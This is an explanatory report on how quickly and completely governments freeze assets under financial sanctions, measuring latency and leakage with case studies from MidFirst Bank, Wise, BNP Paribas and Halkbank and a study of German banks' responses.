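# How fast and how completely states freeze assets: evidence from financial sanctions

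## How an asset freeze works and how its speed and leakage are measured

An asset freeze, called blocking in the US, is a legal order that stops an owner from moving or using property but does not transfer ownership to the state. Anyone judging a freeze has to ask how much time passed between the first sign of it and the moment the money stopped moving, and how much money got away. People have begun to ask the same questions about AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one), because one proposal for stopping a harmful agent is to freeze its funds.

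In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the system. OFAC dates from December 1950, when President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction, according to its *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). Most freezes now target specific names. Adding a person, company, bank or wallet address to a sanctions list is called designation. OFAC's main list, the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN List), has thousands of names, and US persons must block the property of everyone on it. In the EU, the Council, where the member governments meet, adopts the lists, and banks and national authorities apply them directly.

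### From a public threat to a blocked account

The first step in an asset freeze is often public. *Executive Order 14024* (Biden, 2021) authorised the Treasury to block the property of whole categories of people, including anyone operating in Russia's technology or defence sectors and the leaders of the Russian government, but it named nobody. A defence executive in Moscow who read the order in April 2021 could work out that he might be named later, and he had time to act. Biden ruled out warning individuals in advance because he found that people can transfer funds instantaneously, so notice would make the measures "ineffectual".

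Next, officials build the case in secret. *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Office of Inspector General, describes the process. OFAC's investigators collect information until they have "reason to believe" that the target meets the legal criteria, then set it out in an evidentiary memorandum. Other officials rate the sanction's likely impact as low, moderate or high and discuss side effects at meetings hosted by National Security Council staff. OFAC's managers and lawyers clear the file, the Justice Department reviews the legal basis, and the State Department and the intelligence agencies comment. Where it seems appropriate, US officials tell foreign governments shortly before the announcement. OFAC's director then signs a blocking memorandum, or in some cases the Treasury Secretary gives the final approval. By then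 many people know about the planned sanction, though the target is not supposed to.

Outsiders, and perhaps OFAC itself, would find it hard to establish how long this stage lasts. The auditors examined 81 decisions from July 2017 to April 2018 and found that investigators had not consistently completed the case files, where OFAC records its key dates, or closed them on time. OFAC also has a quicker route, called "blocked pending investigation", in which it blocks first and finishes the formal evidence afterwards. The Sentry's *Targeting Dynamic Illicit Financing Networks with Blocked Pending Investigation (BPI) Listings* (2025) argues for using it against corrupt networks that move faster than OFAC can complete the paperwork, but it describes what OFAC could do in theory and does not rely on measured times.

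European authorities also freeze funds without warning. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-147/25* (2026), which concerned a Lithuanian electricity importer, confirmed that a national authority need not warn or hear a company before freezing its funds, because a warning could make the freeze ineffective. The authority must give its reasons as soon as possible afterwards so that the company can challenge the freeze in court.

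A designation stays secret until the Treasury publishes it by issuing a press release, adding the name to the SDN List and printing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The prohibition takes effect immediately. But OFAC sends email alerts about list changes to anyone who signs up, so the target and its bank can learn of the designation at the same moment.

The bank now has to load the new list into its screening software and compare it with its customers and payments. Under the *Office of Foreign Assets Control* chapter of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners, banks should check transfers against the lists before executing them, but a bank with lower sanctions risk may compare its existing customers with the list weekly, monthly or quarterly. An account can therefore stay open for weeks after the bank has started checking outgoing wires against the new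 list, and the bank may first stop a payment long before it blocks the account.

The EU has a tighter rule for payment firms that offer instant transfers, which settle within ten seconds. *Article 5d* (2024), published by Better Regulation, requires these firms to check all their customers immediately after new sanctions take effect and at least once every calendar day. In exchange, they have moved away from screening each payment for certain transfers inside the EU since January 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Lawmakers made this change because most payments flagged by such screening turned out to involve nobody on a sanctions list.

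False matches are also why a person usually reviews the software's alert before the bank blocks a payment. Names resemble one another and transliterations vary, and a bank that searches for close spellings flags more innocent customers. Staff compare the details and decide whether to block the payment, reject it or let it through. They work under pressure because banks are liable for OFAC violations even when they are unintentional (strict liability), and the American Bankers Association says banks must decide "rapidly" after a possible hit.

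If the match is real and a designated party has an interest in the money, the bank moves it into a separate, interest-bearing US account, from which only OFAC can authorise withdrawals. A US bank must hold the money even if the payment is only passing through it between two foreign banks. If a transaction breaks a sanctions rule but no blocked person has an interest in it, the bank rejects it and the sender keeps the money, so rejected payments should not be counted as frozen assets.

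Finally, the bank reports the block to OFAC within 10 business days, and once a year it reports all the blocked property it held on 30 June. The government may therefore not learn what a bank has frozen until two weeks later. EU law requires banks to tell national authorities the account holder, the account number and the value frozen.

Banks sometimes freeze assets that belong to the wrong people, which is called over-blocking. One cause is mistaken identity. The Council of the EU's *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures* (2024) warns of the risk to a refugee who shares a listed person's name and needs an account to receive welfare payments. Over-blocking also follows from the guidance itself, which tells banks to treat all the funds that a listed person owns jointly with someone else as frozen and leaves the other owner to apply for the release of a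 share. In the United States, OFAC created a procedure in 2024 for banks to request the release of money they had blocked by mistake. The bankers' association welcomed the procedure and asked for a deadline for OFAC to answer requests, suggesting 30 days.

### Blocking and the measures that resemble it

Only blocking freezes the target's property, though news coverage often conflates it with other financial sanctions. A correspondent account is an account that one bank holds at another to make payments in a currency or country it cannot reach itself. When OFAC forbids US banks to maintain such accounts for a foreign bank, that bank loses its direct route to dollar payments, but the order does not by itself freeze the bank's property. Disconnection from SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that carries payment messages between banks, affects the bank's money even less directly, because SWIFT holds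 no deposits. A disconnected bank has to find another way to send instructions, which is slow and costly, but its balances at other banks stay usable unless a separate order blocks them.

Secondary sanctions are threats against foreign third parties that deal with a sanctioned party. OFAC warns foreign banks, for instance, that they may lose their US correspondent accounts or be added to the SDN List if they handle certain business for a sanctioned party. OFAC notes that it once made such threats explicit in only a few programmes, such as the one on Iran, but now does so more widely. These threats can reduce the number of places where a target can safely keep money, but they don't increase the value frozen until a bank acts on them.

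### Companies that no list names

Rich targets seldom hold all their assets in their own names, so OFAC applies a 50 percent rule. If blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of a company, directly or through other companies, US persons must treat that company as blocked too, even if OFAC has not listed it. For example, a company is blocked if two designated shareholders own 30 and 25 percent of it. The rule only requires adding up ownership shares, so a bank can apply it on the day of a designation if it knows who the beneficial owners are (the people who really own or control the company, even if the papers name someone else).

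The EU tests for control as well as ownership. Its ownership threshold now matches the American one, after a 2024 revision that, as DLA Piper (2024) reported, changed "more than 50%" to "50% or more". But a company also falls under the freeze if a listed person controls it by some other means, such as the power to appoint most of the board, a right to use the company's assets, or dominant influence in practice. Assessing control takes time because it requires judgement. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-84/24* (2026) established that banks may presume control from a 50 percent shareholding, partly to preserve surprise and speed, as long as the company can contest the presumption afterwards. In the Lithuanian electricity case, the authorities argued that Russia's president can control any company operating in Russia because the regime is autocratic, but the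 Court found that this general claim was not solid evidence of control over the importer's Russian parent.

American practice may be moving the same way. In its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (March 2026), OFAC told banks to look past formal ownership to whoever keeps a practical interest in the property. The law firm Davis Polk sees a tension with the 50 percent rule, since OFAC had already treated one US trust as blocked because a designated man could direct it, although he did not own half of it. This means a bank has to consider more assets for freezing and is less certain on the first day which ones are blocked.

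Governments also let some money out on purpose. A wind-down licence is permission to finish certain dealings with a sanctioned party before a set date. In the two months after it designated a group of companies on 6 April 2018, OFAC issued and amended five general licences (permissions open to a whole class of people) connected with them. Payments under such a licence are lawful, so a fair measurement counts them separately from money that escaped the freeze.

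### Three latencies and a fraction

Three latencies matter in an asset freeze: the time from the threat to the designation, the time from the designation to the blocking of the target's accounts, and the time from the designation to the blocking of unlisted companies that the target owns.

All three latencies depend heavily on the chosen start and end points. The United States designated Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, in December 2022 under the order that Biden had signed in April 2021. The first latency is twenty months if measured from the order, but about ten if measured from the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The third latency can be very short. On 17 December 2020 the EU listed a Belarusian who owned half of a Lithuanian company called EM System, and two Lithuanian banks froze the company's assets the next day. It can also be long. Potanin had transferred a Cypriot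 company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each with one of his minor children as its sole beneficiary, and the United States designated the company and the foundations only in June 2024, eighteen months after it designated him. But the eighteen months measure the time to listing, which overstates the time to the block, because OFAC had already concluded that he kept an interest in the foundations and had stopped their money from passing through US banks.

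For completeness the basic measure is the capture rate, F/W. F is the value frozen, and W is the value the target held when the threat of a freeze became credible. Leakage is the rest:

Leakage = 1 − F/W

Leakage has three parts: value the target moved before designation, value that left between designation and blocking, and value that was never within reach, either because it was in a country that does not apply the freeze or because nobody connected it with its owner.

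A hypothetical case shows how they add up. On 1 March a government announces that it will sanction the people who paid for a coup. One of them holds $100 million, of which $30 million is in a country that will not cooperate. During March he moves $25 million out of the government's reach. When the government designates him on 1 April, $45 million remains within its reach, with $35 million in his own name and $10 million in the account of an unlisted company he owns. His bank blocks the $35 million after two days. The company's bank takes 60 days to work out who owns the company. By then $5 million has gone, and the bank blocks the remaining $5 million.

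The latencies are 31 days, 2 days and 60 days. F is $40 million, so the capture rate is 40 percent and leakage is 60 percent. Of that leakage, 25 percentage points occurred before designation, 5 occurred between designation and blocking, and 30 were never within reach. If the banks had blocked everything within reach immediately on designation, the capture rate would have risen only to 45 percent. Designation on 1 March, before he moved anything, could have raised it to 70 percent. An official could inflate the capture rate to 89 percent by dividing the $40 million by only the $45 million still within reach on 1 April. If a bank had also frozen $2 million belonging to a namesake, the total might be reported as $42 million, although the extra $2 million is over-blocking and should not be counted in F.

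This calculation is rarely possible in real cases because W is seldom known. Banks report what they blocked, which gives F at best. To estimate W, someone must reconstruct a private fortune as it stood on a past date, and the owner had every reason to obscure it. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, several people whom the EU listed after February 2022 had already placed valuable assets in trusts. Only in May 2026 did the Court of Justice of the EU rule, in *Freezing of assets in trust* (2026), that a freeze on assets held by a trust is compatible with EU law. OFAC's examples include a private jet that a blocked oligarch gave to a trust for his wife and went on using. If the gift was a sham, the jet is still his and OFAC can still block it. If he really gave it up after the threat became credible, it counts as value moved before designation, and if he did so years earlier, it was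 never part of W. If shares lose half their value between the threat and the freeze, that loss will also look like leakage unless the analyst values F and W at the same date.

Penalties come with exact figures, but they measure misconduct rather than leakage. In June 2025 OFAC imposed a penalty of $215,988,868 on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, for knowingly managing an investment for a sanctioned oligarch between 2018 and 2021. Managing blocked property is a violation even if none of it leaves the country, and part of GVA's offence was ignoring a subpoena. For banks, according to the FFIEC manual, the maximum penalty can depend on the size of each transaction, and OFAC also considers the quality of the bank's compliance programme. If the same million dollars passes through a bank five times, it counts as five violations, but a bank pays nothing for a lapse that nobody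 discovers, however much money it released.

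## MidFirst Bank, 2020: from designation to blocked account

Outsiders can rarely measure how long a bank takes to block an account after a designation, but they can do so almost to the minute for MidFirst Bank, a large privately owned bank in Oklahoma City. An enforcement release from OFAC (2022) describes what happened.

At 12:36 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 21 September 2020, OFAC added two MidFirst account holders to the SDN List under its sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Between 2:00 and 5:48 p.m. the bank processed five transactions for them, worth $604,000. Over the next two weeks it processed 29 more, worth only $9,879.02 in total. On 5 October the vendor that screened MidFirst's customers told the bank about the two matches, and the bank promptly blocked the accounts, a latency of 14 days.

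OFAC did not name the two customers or say whether they were reacting to the news. The afternoon's payments may have been ordinary business that happened to fall after the designation.

### Why the bank took two weeks

Every day, the vendor checked new customers and existing customers whose details had changed, such as a name or address, against the SDN List. It checked everyone else once a month. MidFirst had misread the contract and believed the daily check covered all its customers. The bank's own check might have caught the two names sooner, but it was also monthly and next ran on the same day as the vendor's.

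With a monthly check, the delay depends on when the designation falls between checks. A customer designated just after one check can keep using the account for up to 30 days, and if designations are spread evenly across the month, the average delay is about 15 days. MidFirst's 14-day delay was therefore roughly what its system would produce on average.

Screening each payment could have stopped the money that afternoon. Crystal Noe, a sanctions compliance consultant quoted in ACFCS's *The Inside Track*, said MidFirst did not compare existing customers' payments with list updates because it relied on the account check. She said most banks similarly leave internal transfers out of payment screening, because screening them only adds false alarms if the account check works.

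In November 2020 MidFirst began rechecking its entire customer base by hand whenever the SDN List changed, and a month later the vendor began running its own full check more often. OFAC closed the case with a Finding of Violation, which carries no fine.

### What a faster check would have saved

The $604,000 overstates what the customers could have taken out. Two of the five transactions that afternoon, worth $400,000, only moved money between one customer's accounts at MidFirst. The other three totaled $204,000, and later transactions added $9,879, for a total of $213,879. The customers may have taken out less than this, because OFAC did not specify how many of the payments were outgoing.

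The table shows how much money could have left the accounts if MidFirst had checked all its customers at different times. This assumes that MidFirst would have blocked the accounts as soon as it found them and that the customers would have behaved the same way.

| Time of the check | Latency | Most that could have left |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour of designation | Under 1 hour | Nothing |
| Midnight the same day | 11 hours 24 minutes | $204,000 |
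| 5 October, as happened | 14 days | $213,879 |

A nightly check would have cut the latency by about 97 percent but reduced the possible outflow by less than 5 percent. To stop the rest, MidFirst would have had to act within 84 minutes, before the first transaction.

OFAC did not publish the balances, so nobody outside the bank and OFAC can calculate a capture rate from these figures. The $213,879 could have been nearly everything the two customers had at MidFirst or a small part of it. The internal transfers don't show which, since the same $200,000 could have moved twice.

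Practitioners drew different lessons from the timing. Peter Piatetsky, who runs the screening company Castellum.AI, said the case showed that real-time screening is very important, and that OFAC had never before published the specific time between a listing and a violation. Piatetsky has a commercial interest in screening, but the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Recent OFAC Enforcement Action Highlights Importance of Real-Time Sanctions Screening* (2022) gave similar advice. Noe disagreed that OFAC had set a six-hour standard, because OFAC had listed the speed of the transactions as a mitigating factor. Noe seems right about how OFAC treats banks, since OFAC counted in MidFirst's favour that 98 percent of the value moved within hours of designation. But Piatetsky's argument is stronger when the concern is leakage, because OFAC was most lenient about the hours in which nearly all the money moved.

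### How quickly the law requires a block

US law gives banks no grace period. Liability is strict, so MidFirst was already in violation that afternoon, although nobody at the bank had noticed the designation. Yet OFAC does not prescribe how banks should avoid such violations. OFAC (2002) told them that no law requires them to use software or scan names, so long as they do not deal with a target or fail to block its property. It also told them to finish analysing a possible match before concluding a transaction. OFAC lets each organisation's policies determine how often it checks customers, but warns that a missed account could lead to a transfer of funds and an enforcement action.

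Bank examiners can test whether those policies work. An archived edition of their manual, the FFIEC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering InfoBase*, directs them to check when a bank last updated its sanctions list and whether it screens all its databases against that list. If they doubt the bank's filter, they can enter test accounts under recently listed names to see whether it flags them. Such a test could have exposed MidFirst's gap before any customer was designated.

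The regulation gives banks 10 business days to report blocked property, counted from the date it "becomes blocked". As TURBOFAC's *Civil Enforcement Information (FOV)* (2013) points out in a commentary on a case against Visa, that could mean the date on which the law blocks the property or the date on which the bank acts. If the period started with the designation, MidFirst's report was due on 5 October, the day it found the accounts. If it started with the bank's action, the ten days only began that day. OFAC now tells banks to count from "the date of the action", which fits the second, more generous interpretation, under which a bank that takes a month to find an account can still report it on time.

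The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, asks countries to freeze assets "without delay", which for UN Security Council designations ideally means within a matter of hours. MidFirst's customers were on an American list, so this definition is only a benchmark here. The bank could have met it by blocking the accounts that evening and still have let out up to $204,000.

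The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation sets a firmer timetable. Firms that offer instant transfers must check their customers immediately after a new freeze takes effect, and at least once every calendar day. Member states must set the maximum fine for failing to do so at 10 percent of a firm's annual turnover or higher. But the regulation forbids firms to check the payer and payee against the EU's freeze lists again during the transfer, which must reach the recipient within ten seconds. The freeze therefore depends on how quickly a firm carries out the "immediate" check, and the regulation doesn't specify a time limit in minutes. A firm that ran only a daily check at midnight would have breached the rule and, in a case like MidFirst's, missed all the large payments.

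The regulation may not produce the data needed to find out how often that happens. Firms must report the share of instant payments they reject because of EU freezes, and by October 2028 the European Commission must assess how well the new procedure prevents "unnecessary hindering" of payments. Neither task requires measuring how much money leaves accounts before they are blocked.

### Delays after the alert, and matches that never come

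MidFirst blocked the accounts promptly once it knew about them. Other firms have delayed for days after their software found the customer. The clearest example is the payments company Wise. The UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) timed each step of that case in its *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2023).

OFSI listed the person at 11:05 a.m. on Wednesday 29 June 2022. Wise's data provider added the name to its list almost 14 hours later, at 12:59 a.m. on Thursday. At 4:20 a.m., Wise's software raised an alert and suspended the account of a company that the person owned or controlled. The suspension stopped transfers but left the debit card working, and at 7:25 a.m. an employee of the company withdrew £250 in cash. Early on Friday, a Wise employee judged the match likely to be real and passed it to a specialist team. The team did not look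 at it that day and did not work weekends, so Wise did not block the card until 11:02 a.m. on Monday.

The latency was therefore about 17 hours for transfers and three minutes short of five days for the card. Wise had deliberately left cards working while staff investigated alerts, because most alerts were false and it did not want to cut off innocent customers. After the breach, it began blocking cards as soon as a possible match appeared and had its specialist team work weekends. The first change removes the delay between match and block but cuts off more innocent customers.

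Vanquis Bank, a British credit card provider, was slow to restrict an account even with advance warning. OFSI's *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2025) describes a counter-terrorism case in which officials told Vanquis a day ahead that they were about to designate someone who might be a customer, without naming the person. The bank's software raised an alert at about 8:30 a.m. on the day after the designation, and the customer withdrew £200 at 9:43 a.m. Vanquis aimed to review alerts within a day, but it had moved staff to clear up an earlier software problem and restricted the account only eight days after the designation. By then the customer had spent another £8.99. The customer could still have withdrawn the £200 even if the bank had met its one-day target. OFSI, like OFAC in the MidFirst case, treated the withdrawal's early timing as potentially mitigating.

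Frequent screening also does little if the software cannot recognise the name. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) reports that the office published a £160,000 penalty against Bank of Scotland in January 2026. Mondaq's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* reports that a designated customer had opened an account with a UK passport that used a common alternative spelling of the name, and the sanctions filter missed it. The bank processed 24 payments to or from the account, worth £77,383.39, between 8 and 24 February 2023. It discovered the customer because the alternative spelling appeared on a separate list of politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions and their associates).

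Sometimes the listed person is not the main account holder. Orrick's *OFAC settles with bank for alleged Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Sanctions Regulations violations* (2022) describes a bank that paid $430,500 to settle after processing 214 transactions, worth $155,189, on an account whose additional cardholder had been designated. Duane Morris' *OFSI Fines Bank £165,000 For Processing Transfers To An Entity* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OFSI fined Deutsche Bank's London branch over two payments in 2022 to a company wholly owned by a designated person.

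The longest delays in recent American settlements occurred outside banks. ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) reports that one individual agreed to pay $1,092,000 for dealing in a sanctioned Russian oligarch's family trust from April 2018 to June 2022. IMG Academy, a sports school in Florida, signed annual tuition agreements with two designated people between 2018 and 2022 and later settled for $1.72 million, according to JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Update*. A freeze binds every US person, but a school is less likely than a bank to check its customers against the sanctions list.

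### How typical these cases are

Enforcement cases record only failures, so they don't show how long banks typically take to block an account after a designation. A bank that blocks an account within ten minutes files a report with OFAC, and the public never hears about it. The published cases also exclude undiscovered failures. Banks that deliberately hid sanctioned payments pose a different problem from banks that overlooked a name. The cases are also published late. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) found that in two recent British cases three years passed between the firm's voluntary disclosure and the penalty, so a case published this year may describe a screening system that the firm has since replaced.

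*Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) is a better guide to ordinary practice. It reviews more than 150 financial firms that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had assessed since February 2022. About two-thirds said they loaded list updates within a day of notification, and 76 percent screened names daily. Around 44 percent reported resolving name alerts within one working day on average, while over a quarter took three to five days. These figures cannot be added to get a typical freezing time, because the FCA did not publish how the steps combine within each firm, and a firm may restrict an account while it investigates. But they suggest that many firms need a day or more to confirm a match, whereas MidFirst's customers made their large payments within about five hours. The reported breaches also included customers moving money out shortly after a designation and firms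 releasing payments while an alert was waiting for review.

The FCA also tested the software. When it used names exactly as they appear on the sanctions list, 90 percent of the alerts identified the right person or organisation. With slight changes, such as a different spelling, the figure fell to 75 percent. These percentages cover only the alerts raised, so they do not measure how many listed names passed without one. Some systems failed on names that were too long or skipped single-word names, and several firms had to ask their vendors why.

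Few firms have had much practice with real cases. Among those that reported automated or repeated screening in 2024–25, 95 percent had found no true match among their customers since 2022. Most of them probably had no sanctioned customers to find, so they have never had to freeze a customer's assets under time pressure.

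## From BNP Paribas to Halkbank: banks that moved sanctioned money

MidFirst and Wise let money out because they were slow to deal with a listed customer. BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, knew who its sanctioned customers were and moved their money through New York for years. A foreign company usually makes dollar payments through a foreign bank, and the US bank that handles them relies on information from the foreign bank. If the foreign bank hides the customer's identity, the payments can continue until an investigator finds out.

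### BNP Paribas

BNP pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 9 July 2014 to conspiring to violate US sanctions (U.S. Department of Justice, *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court*, 2014). The facts are unusually firm because the bank agreed to them. In the plea papers, it admitted moving at least $8,833,600,000 through the US financial system between 2004 and 2012 for sanctioned parties in Sudan, Iran and Cuba (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A*, 2014). At least $4.3 billion of this involved parties on the SDN List.

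The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* breaks down the total sanctioned money by country. BNP processed about $6.4 billion for Sudanese parties between July 2006 and June 2007, $1.747 billion for Cuban parties between October 2004 and early 2010, and more than $650 million for parties tied to Iran, some of it as late as 2012. These amounts already come to about $8.8 billion, so the total seems to leave out most of the Sudanese business before July 2006. BNP admitted that this business began in 2002, so the total is best read as a minimum.

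Sudan depended heavily on BNP Paribas. President Clinton blocked the Sudanese government's property under US jurisdiction in November 1997. Soon afterwards, BNP's Geneva subsidiary agreed to become the only European correspondent bank for a bank owned by the Sudanese government. By 2006 the subsidiary managed letters of credit (banks' promises to pay sellers once the shipping papers are in order) for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. More than 90 percent of these letters were in dollars. The Sudanese bank's deposits in Geneva made up about half of Sudan's foreign currency assets.

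US law did not block those deposits while they stayed in Switzerland. But a dollar payment from them normally passed through a bank in New York, which had to stop it. BNP kept identifying details out of the payment messages, so the bank's screening software had no name to match. Faster screening, which some practitioners recommended after the MidFirst case, would not have helped. US banks did catch some Cuban payments in 2006, but BNP disguised them and sent them again.

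In the year that BNP moved $6.4 billion for Sudanese parties, it averaged about $17.5 million a day. At that rate, the bank would have moved $213,879, the most that MidFirst's two customers could have withdrawn in two weeks, in about 18 minutes.

In August 2005, long before prosecutors acted, a senior compliance officer at BNP warned colleagues in Geneva that "we are circumventing the US embargo". After that warning, the bank moved $6.4 billion, 72 percent of the total in the plea. The Iranian transactions continued for nearly two years after the bank opened an internal investigation and promised to cooperate with the US government.

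BNP pleaded guilty 10 years after the charged conspiracy began and 12 years after the first Sudanese violations it admitted. It agreed to pay $8.9736 billion, made up of a $140 million fine and a forfeiture (the surrender of money linked to a crime) equal to the $8.8336 billion it had moved. OFAC set its own fine at $963 million, which BNP's payments to the Justice Department covered. New York's financial regulator also required the bank to part with 13 employees, including the group's chief operating officer, and suspended dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved.

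BNP Paribas paid the penalty, and Sudan, Cuba and Iran kept the benefit of the payments the bank had processed, so the penalty does not increase the capture rate.

### Halkbank and Iran's oil money

Turkey bought oil and gas from Iran by paying into accounts at Halkbank, a Turkish bank majority-owned by the state. The accounts were in the names of Iran's central bank and its national oil and gas companies. OFAC could not simply block accounts in Turkey, so the United States used secondary sanctions to make foreign banks restrict what Iran did with its oil money. Iran could spend the money on trade with Turkey, within limits, or on food and medicine.

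Prosecutors alleged that Halkbank helped Iran get around these limits between about 2012 and 2016. The US Department of Justice's *Turkish Bank Charged In Manhattan Federal Court* summarises the October 2019 indictment, which describes two main channels. In one, the bank let Iran's oil and gas proceeds pay for gold, some of which benefited the Iranian government and some of which never went to Iran, in breach of the rule on bilateral trade. In the other, it processed payments for food and medicine that nobody had bought. Prosecutors put the total at about $20 billion. They also alleged that officials in Iran and Turkey protected the scheme, some in return for bribes worth tens of millions of dollars, and that senior bank officers lied to the US Treasury so that Halkbank would keep its correspondent accounts.

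Halkbank pleaded not guilty and never stood trial, so no court has decided whether the bank itself was guilty. But on 3 January 2018, after a five-week trial, a jury convicted Mehmet Hakan Atilla, its deputy general manager for international banking, on five of six counts, including conspiring to use the US financial system for transactions barred by sanctions. Judge Richard Berman sentenced him that May to 32 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Turkish Banker Mehmet Hakan Atilla Sentenced To 32 Months* (2018). The evidence at trial included his lies to Treasury officials and false documents that made payments for Iran look like food purchases.

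Reza Zarrab, the gold trader at the centre of the scheme, pleaded guilty in October 2017 and helped the prosecutors. The same judge spared him prison on 14 July 2026 (Bloss and Hall, 2026, *Sanctions Evader Zarrab Avoids Prison After Aiding U.S. Prosecutors*).

The verdict and the guilty plea establish that the scheme existed and that a senior banker took part in it, but not the $20 billion figure. Much less than that may have passed through the United States. Prosecutors said at Atilla's sentencing that US banks had processed hundreds of millions of dollars of the illicit transactions.

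The case against the bank then stalled for years over immunity. Halkbank argued that, because it belonged to a foreign state, US courts could not try it. In *Turkiye Halk Bankasi A. S. v. United States* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the statute on foreign states' immunity does not cover criminal cases. The Court left open whether older, judge-made law protected the bank, and a federal appeals court decided on 22 October 2024 that it did not. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 6 October 2025 (docket for *Turkiye Halk Bankasi A.S., aka Halkbank, Petitioner v. United States*, 2025).

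Prosecutors were now free to take the bank to trial, but five months later they settled. In a deferred prosecution agreement of 6 March 2026, they suspended the charges and agreed to drop them if Halkbank stayed out of transactions that benefit Iran and hired an outside expert to review its compliance. The accounting firm EY finished the review on 11 May, according to the law firm Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026). Judge Berman approved the dismissal on 17 June, and prosecutors cannot bring the same charges again.

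Halkbank paid nothing and admitted no crime. A prosecutor told the court that the deal grew out of diplomacy over a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, in which Turkey had played an "instrumental role", according to Reuters' *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey’s Halkbank after Trump deal* (2026). Five senators objected in their *Letter to Acting AG Blanche re Halkbank* (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wrote that every other such agreement the administration had announced included a payment, unless the defendant could show it was unable to pay. They also pointed out that much of what Halkbank had promised to avoid was already illegal.

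If the allegations are true, Halkbank fits this report's definition of leakage better than BNP does. BNP's $8.8 billion was a flow of payments, while Halkbank held a pool of money that US rules were meant to keep in place, and prosecutors alleged that $20 billion left it. Halkbank was also the only bank that held the proceeds of the Iranian oil company's sales to Turkey, so its ledgers could in principle show how much money was there to begin with. Calculating a leakage rate would require that amount, even if the $20 billion were proven.

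### What the other settlements can show

The BNP case was the seventh major case of this type that the Manhattan district attorney had resolved since 2009. Together, the seven brought in about $12 billion in forfeitures, almost three quarters of it from BNP. The table compares BNP's settlement with five others and measures delay from the first violation to the settlement.

| Bank and year of settlement | Years of conduct | Value of the payments | Penalty | Delay |
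|---|---|---|---|---|
| ING, 2012 | Early 1990s–2007 | Over $2 billion | $619 million | About 20 years |
| HSBC, 2012 | Mid-1990s–2006 | About $660 million | $1.92 billion* | About 17 years |
| Standard Chartered, 2012 | 2001–2007 | Disputed | $667 million | 11 years |
| BNP Paribas, 2014 | 2002–2012 | At least $8.83 billion | $8.97 billion | 12 years |
| Commerzbank, 2015 | 2002–2008 | $263 million | $1.45 billion* | 13 years |
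| Standard Chartered, 2019 | 2007–2011 | About $240 million | Over $1 billion | 12 years |

*Also covers failures to prevent money laundering.

The delays are the most reliable figures in the table. Every bank settled more than a decade after its first violation, and in most cases years after the payments had stopped. The investigations led to penalties for the banks but came too late to freeze the money.

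The values are less reliable, as the dispute over Standard Chartered shows. In August 2012 New York's financial regulator accused the bank of hiding about 60,000 transactions for Iranian clients, worth at least $250 billion. Standard Chartered replied that less than $14 million of its Iranian payments had broken the rules. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 18,000, mainly because the regulator counted all the payments it said the bank had concealed, while Standard Chartered counted only those that fell outside an exemption. Until November 2008, the exemption let US banks handle a dollar payment connected with Iran if it was only in transit between two banks that were neither American nor Iranian.

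The table also can't show what share of sanctioned payments got through, because nobody knows how many were attempted. If US banks had blocked $1 billion of payments from BNP's sanctioned customers over the same years, about 90 percent by value would have got through. If they had blocked $100 billion, about 8 percent would have. Even a total of blocked payments for a whole sanctions programme would not be enough, because it would have to cover the same customers and years as the payments that got through.

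The payments also don't measure wealth, since the same money can pass through New York many times a year. If BNP's customers sent each dollar through ten times, the $8.8 billion in payments would represent about $880 million in assets. The share of Sudan's foreign currency held in Geneva is more informative than anything in the table, since it shows that one uncooperative bank could give a government access to dollars on a national scale.

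### How German banks responded to sanctions

The settlements cover only banks that investigators caught. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) studies the whole German banking sector, using the monthly reports that banks must file with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The reports cover assets abroad, mostly loans, and list the holdings of each bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries separately. The data run from March 2002 to December 2015 and include eleven episodes in which the EU imposed financial sanctions, either alone or on behalf of the UN.

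The researchers compared how a bank's holdings changed in countries that came under sanctions with how they changed elsewhere. In simplified form, their model is:

log(A) = β × Sanction + γ × Sanction × Abroad + controls

A is the value of the assets one bank office holds in one country in a given month. Sanction equals 1 while sanctions on that country are in force, and Abroad equals 1 if the office is outside Germany. The controls remove lasting differences between bank-country pairs, as well as changes in each bank's overall business over time. The effect of sanctions is β for offices in Germany and β + γ for offices abroad.

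Offices in Germany cut their positions in sanctioned countries by about 38 percent (the estimate of β was −0.47). The change at the average foreign office of a German bank was statistically indistinguishable from zero (the sum was 0.06).

The foreign offices varied widely around their average. The researchers divided all the offices by whether their host country belonged to the Financial Action Task Force, which they took as a sign of the country's commitment to enforcing sanctions. Offices in member countries, including Germany, cut their positions by 27 percent, while those elsewhere increased theirs by 66 percent. In countries that the task force had declared non-cooperative, the increase was 126 percent, but that figure is based on only nine host countries.

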